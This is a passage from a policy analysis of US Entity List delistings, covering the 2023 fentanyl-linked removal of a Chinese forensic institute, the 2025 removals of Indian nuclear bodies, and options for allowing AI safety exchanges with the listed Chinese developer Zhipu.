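In *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2020), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) implicated the institute and eight other organisations in China's repression of Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang, including mass arbitrary detention, forced labour and high-technology surveillance. BIS did not describe the institute's specific role. Exporters needed a licence to send the institute anything subject to the Export Administration Regulations. BIS said it would review applications case by case for a short list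 of goods, such as medical products that protect against chemical or biological agents, and apply a presumption of denial to everything else.

China complained that the listing also hampered its National Narcotics Laboratory, which the same ministry leads. In September 2021 the Chinese embassy in Washington said the listing had "seriously affected" the identification of fentanyl substances and damaged China's goodwill, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China Primer* (2022). The service, which advises Congress, judged that China appeared to back away from further drug cooperation after the listing. But China had other grievances too, and it formally suspended that cooperation only in August 2022, along with work in four other areas, in response to House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan.

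It was also the one Washington could most easily remove. In Beijing in 2023, Secretary of State Antony Blinken proposed a new working group on fentanyl. Chinese officials insisted that the United States first lift the restrictions on the institute, according to NCJA's *U.S. Seeks to Revive China's Help in Fighting Fentanyl Production*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. By 14 November Washington was ready to do so, according to a source cited in *US set to take action to win China's cooperation on fentanyl* (2023), a news agency report in Cyprus Mail. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in California the next day and agreed to resume cooperation. The removal took effect on 16 November.

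The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Entity List Removal* (2023) gave no policy reason for the removal, citing only "a removal proposal" and the End-User Review Committee's review. But State Department spokesman Matthew Miller called the listing "a barrier to achieving cooperation" and said the removal was appropriate given the steps China was willing to take (Ching, *US Lifts Sanctions on Chinese Institute to Seek Fentanyl Cooperation*, 2023).

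The barrier could have been practical, political or both. If a drug laboratory could not buy American instruments or chemicals, BIS could have solved that problem by promising to consider licences for them case by case, as it already did for some protective goods. But China wanted the institute off the list altogether, which suggests that it objected to the accusation as well as the lost supplies. Similarly, a narrow exemption for AI safety work could make exchanges lawful without satisfying a company or government offended by the listing itself.

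### What China did afterwards

China took several steps against fentanyl after the summit. The table draws on Liu's *China's Role in America's Fentanyl Crisis* (2026), congressional testimony by a Council on Foreign Relations scholar, and on the Congressional Research Service's *China Primer* (2026).

| Date | Chinese measure |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | Warned companies about selling chemicals that could be used to make drugs |
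| January 2024 | Hosted the first meeting of a joint counternarcotics working group |
| September 2024 | Began controlling seven more substances, including three fentanyl precursors (chemicals used to make the drug) |
| June 2025 | Announced controls on the last fentanyl precursors then under international control |
| November 2025 | Placed export controls on 13 chemicals going to North America |
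| May 2026 | Added three chemicals to those export controls |

Scientists also began to meet again, apparently restoring the technical contact that the two sides had lacked while the institute was listed. When the White House drug policy director visited Beijing in June 2024, the two governments agreed to alert each other to newly detected drugs and to continue regular exchanges between scientists, according to the White House (2024). China announced controls on 46 more substances during the visit.

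The earlier measures are better evidence that the removal restored cooperation, because China later had new reasons to act that were unrelated to the institute. In August 2024 the White House's *Statement from NSC Acting Spokesperson Sean Savett on the PRC's Announcement* (2024) counted three significant rounds of new drug controls since Biden and Xi had met. From February 2025 Donald Trump imposed tariffs over fentanyl, and China's export controls of November 2025 and May 2026 each followed a summit between him and Xi.

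Enforcement is harder to assess. Liu describes one encouraging case, in which China's police ministry told the US Justice Department that it had arrested people at a chemical company, Hubei Aoks, and that the company had been dissolved. China also claims that the two sides have exchanged information more than a hundred times, but American statements are not detailed enough to confirm this. The State Department called Chinese enforcement "uneven and opaque" in 2025. Overall, Liu sees "real but incomplete progress".

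American deaths involving synthetic opioids fell by about a third between 2023 and 2024, from 72,776 to 47,735. Liu warns against treating China's contribution to the decline as settled. Researchers who suspect a disruption in fentanyl supplies date its start to the middle or end of 2023, so it may have begun before the removal. Wider access to naloxone, a drug that reverses overdoses, and better treatment could also explain part of the decline.

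### Was a human-rights measure traded away?

In December 2023 four Republican senators asked the Commerce Department to put the institute back on the list. They argued that Washington should lift restrictions only after China had stopped producing fentanyl precursors (Office of Senator Bill Hagerty, *Hagerty, Blackburn, Britt, Vance Urge Biden Admin to Return China Lab*, 2023). Rayhan Asat, a Uyghur human rights lawyer, told VOA that the fentanyl problem was urgent but that the abuses against Uyghurs also remained a grave concern.

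Commerce officials defended the decision before a House subcommittee. Matthew Axelrod, who oversaw export enforcement, said the listing had impeded cooperation on a drug problem that was killing Americans in every district. Thea Rozman Kendler, his counterpart for export administration, said officials had also weighed human rights and that Commerce, State, Defense and Energy had agreed unanimously, according to the South China Morning Post's *China 'not willing' to cooperate on fentanyl crisis until institute was removed*.

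The criticism that the removal was a trade is fair, because BIS published no finding that the institute had stopped the conduct behind its listing or no longer posed a significant risk. Officials instead justified the removal by what China would do about drugs. The trade was not necessarily a bad one, since the listing restricted only exports, BIS removed no other Xinjiang-related entry in the same rule, and even a small reduction in fentanyl supplies could save many lives. But Washington removed the institute without saying that anything had improved for the people the listing was meant to protect.

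Representative Cory Mills raised a problem that matters more for AI when he asked whether the United States would also have to delist Huawei if China offered to help on climate change. If Washington offers delistings in exchange for cooperation, Beijing has a reason to withhold cooperation until it gets one. Felbab-Brown and Dews, in *The fentanyl pipeline and China's role in the US opioid crisis*, describe a similar pattern in China's drug policy, in which China cooperates with countries when relations are good, denies cooperation when they worsen, and expects tangible rewards.

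China has not publicly made Zhipu's removal a condition of talks on AI safety. It agreed to the September 2026 AI dialogue while both Zhipu and BAAI were on the Entity List, so Washington did not need to delist Zhipu to start such talks. The case for delisting Zhipu would be stronger if Beijing offered something new in return, such as letting Zhipu and foreign laboratories test unreleased models together.

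### India's nuclear laboratories

The Indian removals were published on 16 January 2025, in the same document as Zhipu's listing. The End-User Review Committee removed Indian Rare Earths, the Indira Gandhi Atomic Research Center and the Bhabha Atomic Research Center from an entry covering bodies under India's Department of Atomic Energy.

BIS said in the Federal Register that removing the Indian laboratories would reduce barriers to energy cooperation, "including joint research and development". It also hoped for more secure supplies of critical minerals and cited a commitment by the US and Indian leaders to speed up their cooperation. The US government thus acknowledged that a listing can obstruct joint research, in the same rule that created this obstacle for Zhipu.

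BIS did not claim that the danger had disappeared. It noted that India has openly tested nuclear weapons, and it kept some facilities on the list: reactors outside international inspection, plants that enrich or reprocess nuclear fuel, and plants that make heavy water. For the three delisted bodies, BIS went back to controlling exports by their intended use. Before the removal, an exporter needed a licence to send them any item subject to the EAR, whatever its purpose. Afterwards, BIS's nuclear end-use rule required a licence if the exporter knew, or had reason to know, that the item was for a prohibited nuclear activity.

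A similar arrangement for Zhipu would let American institutions send it ordinary research material but still require a licence for anything meant for military use. This would be harder to enforce than it was in India, where a reactor or an enrichment plant occupies its own site and BIS could leave it on the list after removing the research centre that works with it. An AI developer may use the same model and engineers to serve a bank and an army. Once Zhipu had test software, the American sender would have little chance of finding out which team used it.

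The two cases also differ politically. BIS said the Indian removals fitted the strategic direction of the US-India partnership. BIS treats China's military modernisation as a threat, so the Defense Department would have much less reason to vote for a removal that helped a Chinese developer.

### How an organisation gets off the list

Either the listed organisation or a member agency can start a removal, which then needs a unanimous vote. In the Chinese institute's case, BIS referred to a "proposal", which suggests that an agency started the process. In an undated notice about another removal, BIS said it had approved the listed person's own request.

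A company that asks to be removed from the list needs evidence about the conduct for which BIS listed it. In November 2025, for example, BIS delisted Arrow China Electronics Trading, an electronics distributor, after reviewing additional information and receiving commitments to strengthen export compliance, according to KPMG's *U.S. BIS removes entity, aliases from Entity List* (2025). BIS concluded that the company did not pose a significant risk.

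Arrow's delisting, however, is a poor guide to Zhipu's chances of removal. Caixin's *美国暂停50%股权穿透监管规则一年 一家中国实体移出“实体清单* (2025) reported that the delisted company was the Chinese subsidiary of Arrow Electronics, which trades on the New York Stock Exchange. An American parent can change a subsidiary's procedures, and US authorities can hold the parent accountable if it breaks its promises. Zhipu has no such parent, and better export paperwork would not address the accusation that its research helps the Chinese army.

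Chinese parties have also come off a milder list, the Unverified List, which BIS keeps for foreign parties whose legitimacy it could not confirm through checks on how they use American goods (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023). In December 2023, BIS removed four Chinese parties after completing its checks. A company on this list needs to show that it is what it claims to be, which is easier than disproving military ties.

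These cases show that removal is possible, but not how often Chinese firms that request it succeed. BIS publishes a rule when it removes a name but need not publish one when it refuses, so a count of removals would miss the companies that asked and failed, as well as those that never thought it worth asking. One of the two Chinese entries discussed here was for a police institute whose removal the Chinese government demanded, and the other was for an American company's subsidiary. Neither case gives an independent Chinese AI developer much reason to expect removal.

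### An exception for safety exchanges

The three options that follow are the author's own, built from existing BIS rules, though others may have made similar proposals.

BIS could create a licence exception, a standing permission to send certain items without applying for a licence. It would allow sharing for AI safety work, as the 2024 standards rule did for work on technical standards, and could likewise cover only less sensitive technology and software. An American laboratory could then send Zhipu private warnings about flaws in its safeguards, reports of accidents, and unpublished tests of whether a model deceives its users. The exception would not cover model weights, training methods, advanced chips or detailed answers about making weapons.

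An exception for private warnings is the easiest to defend. Under the present rules, a laboratory may need a licence to tell Zhipu privately about a method that defeats its safeguards, but not to publish the method. An exception would let the laboratory warn Zhipu without publishing the method where criminals could find it.

Test software carries more risk. For example, a safety team could use a set of 500 hacking tasks, with a program that automatically scores each attempt, to learn whether a model is dangerous. Another team could use the same scores as rewards in training to improve a model's hacking ability. The army might benefit even if the American sender had an honest purpose. BIS could reduce this risk by excluding automated cyber and weapons tests, or by allowing only small samples for checking whether a developer's own method works.

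BIS should also require senders to keep copies and report each exchange to it soon afterwards. Reporting would let officials see whether companies were labelling ordinary product development as safety work, though it would not prevent abuse. BIS could then narrow the exception without reconstructing what had already gone to China.

The exception would limit what Zhipu could gain, because the military concern behind its listing would remain. The argument for it is that Americans can also suffer if a widely used Chinese model helps terrorists or behaves unpredictably, so some small transfers may be worth the risk. That argument is strong for sharing warnings and much weaker for sharing complete test suites.

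If BIS changed the review policy in Zhipu's own entry, the committee would have to agree unanimously. A general exception, like the standards rule, would instead change the regulations for a class of exchanges. Other departments would still want a say, but no company's entry would have to change, and the exception would also apply to any Chinese developers BIS listed later.

### Written guidance on permitted contact

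BIS could publish answers to the questions that safety researchers are likely to ask, such as whether an American may attend a closed meeting with Zhipu's staff or comment on its draft safety framework, and what she may say about a flaw in its model. The agency already publishes such answers about dealings with listed universities. In the Indian rule, it told exporters to seek guidance if they were unsure about a nuclear use.

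Guidance would help most with over-compliance. When IEEE barred Huawei's reviewers in 2019, clarification from the Commerce Department ended the ban within days. A university lawyer with a relevant example from BIS could approve a visit more quickly, and could point to that example if a politician later objected.

This option offers little room for abuse because it would permit nothing new. A researcher might stretch an example to fit a transfer that BIS had not considered, so the agency would need to state the limits of each example. Cautious institutions seem more likely to make the opposite mistake, treating the examples as a complete list and refusing any lawful contact that BIS had not mentioned. BIS could say that the examples are not exhaustive, but NeurIPS's ban in 2026 shows that institutions can misjudge what is allowed even when good guidance exists.

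Guidance would not change the military concern, because Zhipu would receive nothing that it cannot lawfully receive now. For the same reason, it would not help a laboratory that needs to send a secret test. Guidance is still the best place to start because it takes little effort, requires no vote on any company and would show how much contact has been lost to uncertainty. If American institutions still avoided Zhipu after clear guidance, the main obstacle would probably be distrust or competition.

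### Delisting in return for verified conduct

The most ambitious option is to remove Zhipu from the Entity List if it meets published conditions and outsiders can verify that it has. The conditions would have to concern military work. Zhipu might agree to take no contracts from the Chinese army or its suppliers, disclose its government customers, and let an auditor acceptable to both countries inspect its sales records. BIS would keep its military end-use rules, much as it kept nuclear controls for the delisted Indian bodies.

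A safety framework should not be enough to get Zhipu delisted, because it would not show who buys the company's models. A framework written to earn a delisting would also be weak evidence of real concern about safety, as is a pledge signed for protection.

Verification would be difficult. BIS can send someone to check where a machine is, but software and engineering advice leave less to inspect. Chinese secrecy rules might prevent Zhipu from disclosing an army contract, and an honest auditor could miss work done through an intermediary or an unlisted affiliate. Zhipu also cannot stop the army from downloading its open weights. The conditions could cover only help the company deliberately provides, such as adapting a model for a military customer, which would not satisfy officials who object to any military use.

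If Zhipu broke its promises, the committee could put it back on the list by majority vote. This threat works only if the Commerce Department publishes the decision, which it reportedly failed to do for DeepSeek. A company released during a trade truce might reasonably doubt that anyone would relist it.

BIS could reduce the risk by acting in stages. It might first allow case-by-case review of licences for safety tests, then consider full removal after two or three years of clean audits. Unlike a safety exception, this would address the accusation against Zhipu directly. But Zhipu would have to open its records to auditors, Beijing would have to permit it, and four American departments would have to agree that the evidence was sufficient. Zhipu may prefer to stay listed, since it has raised billions of dollars and released new models while on the list.
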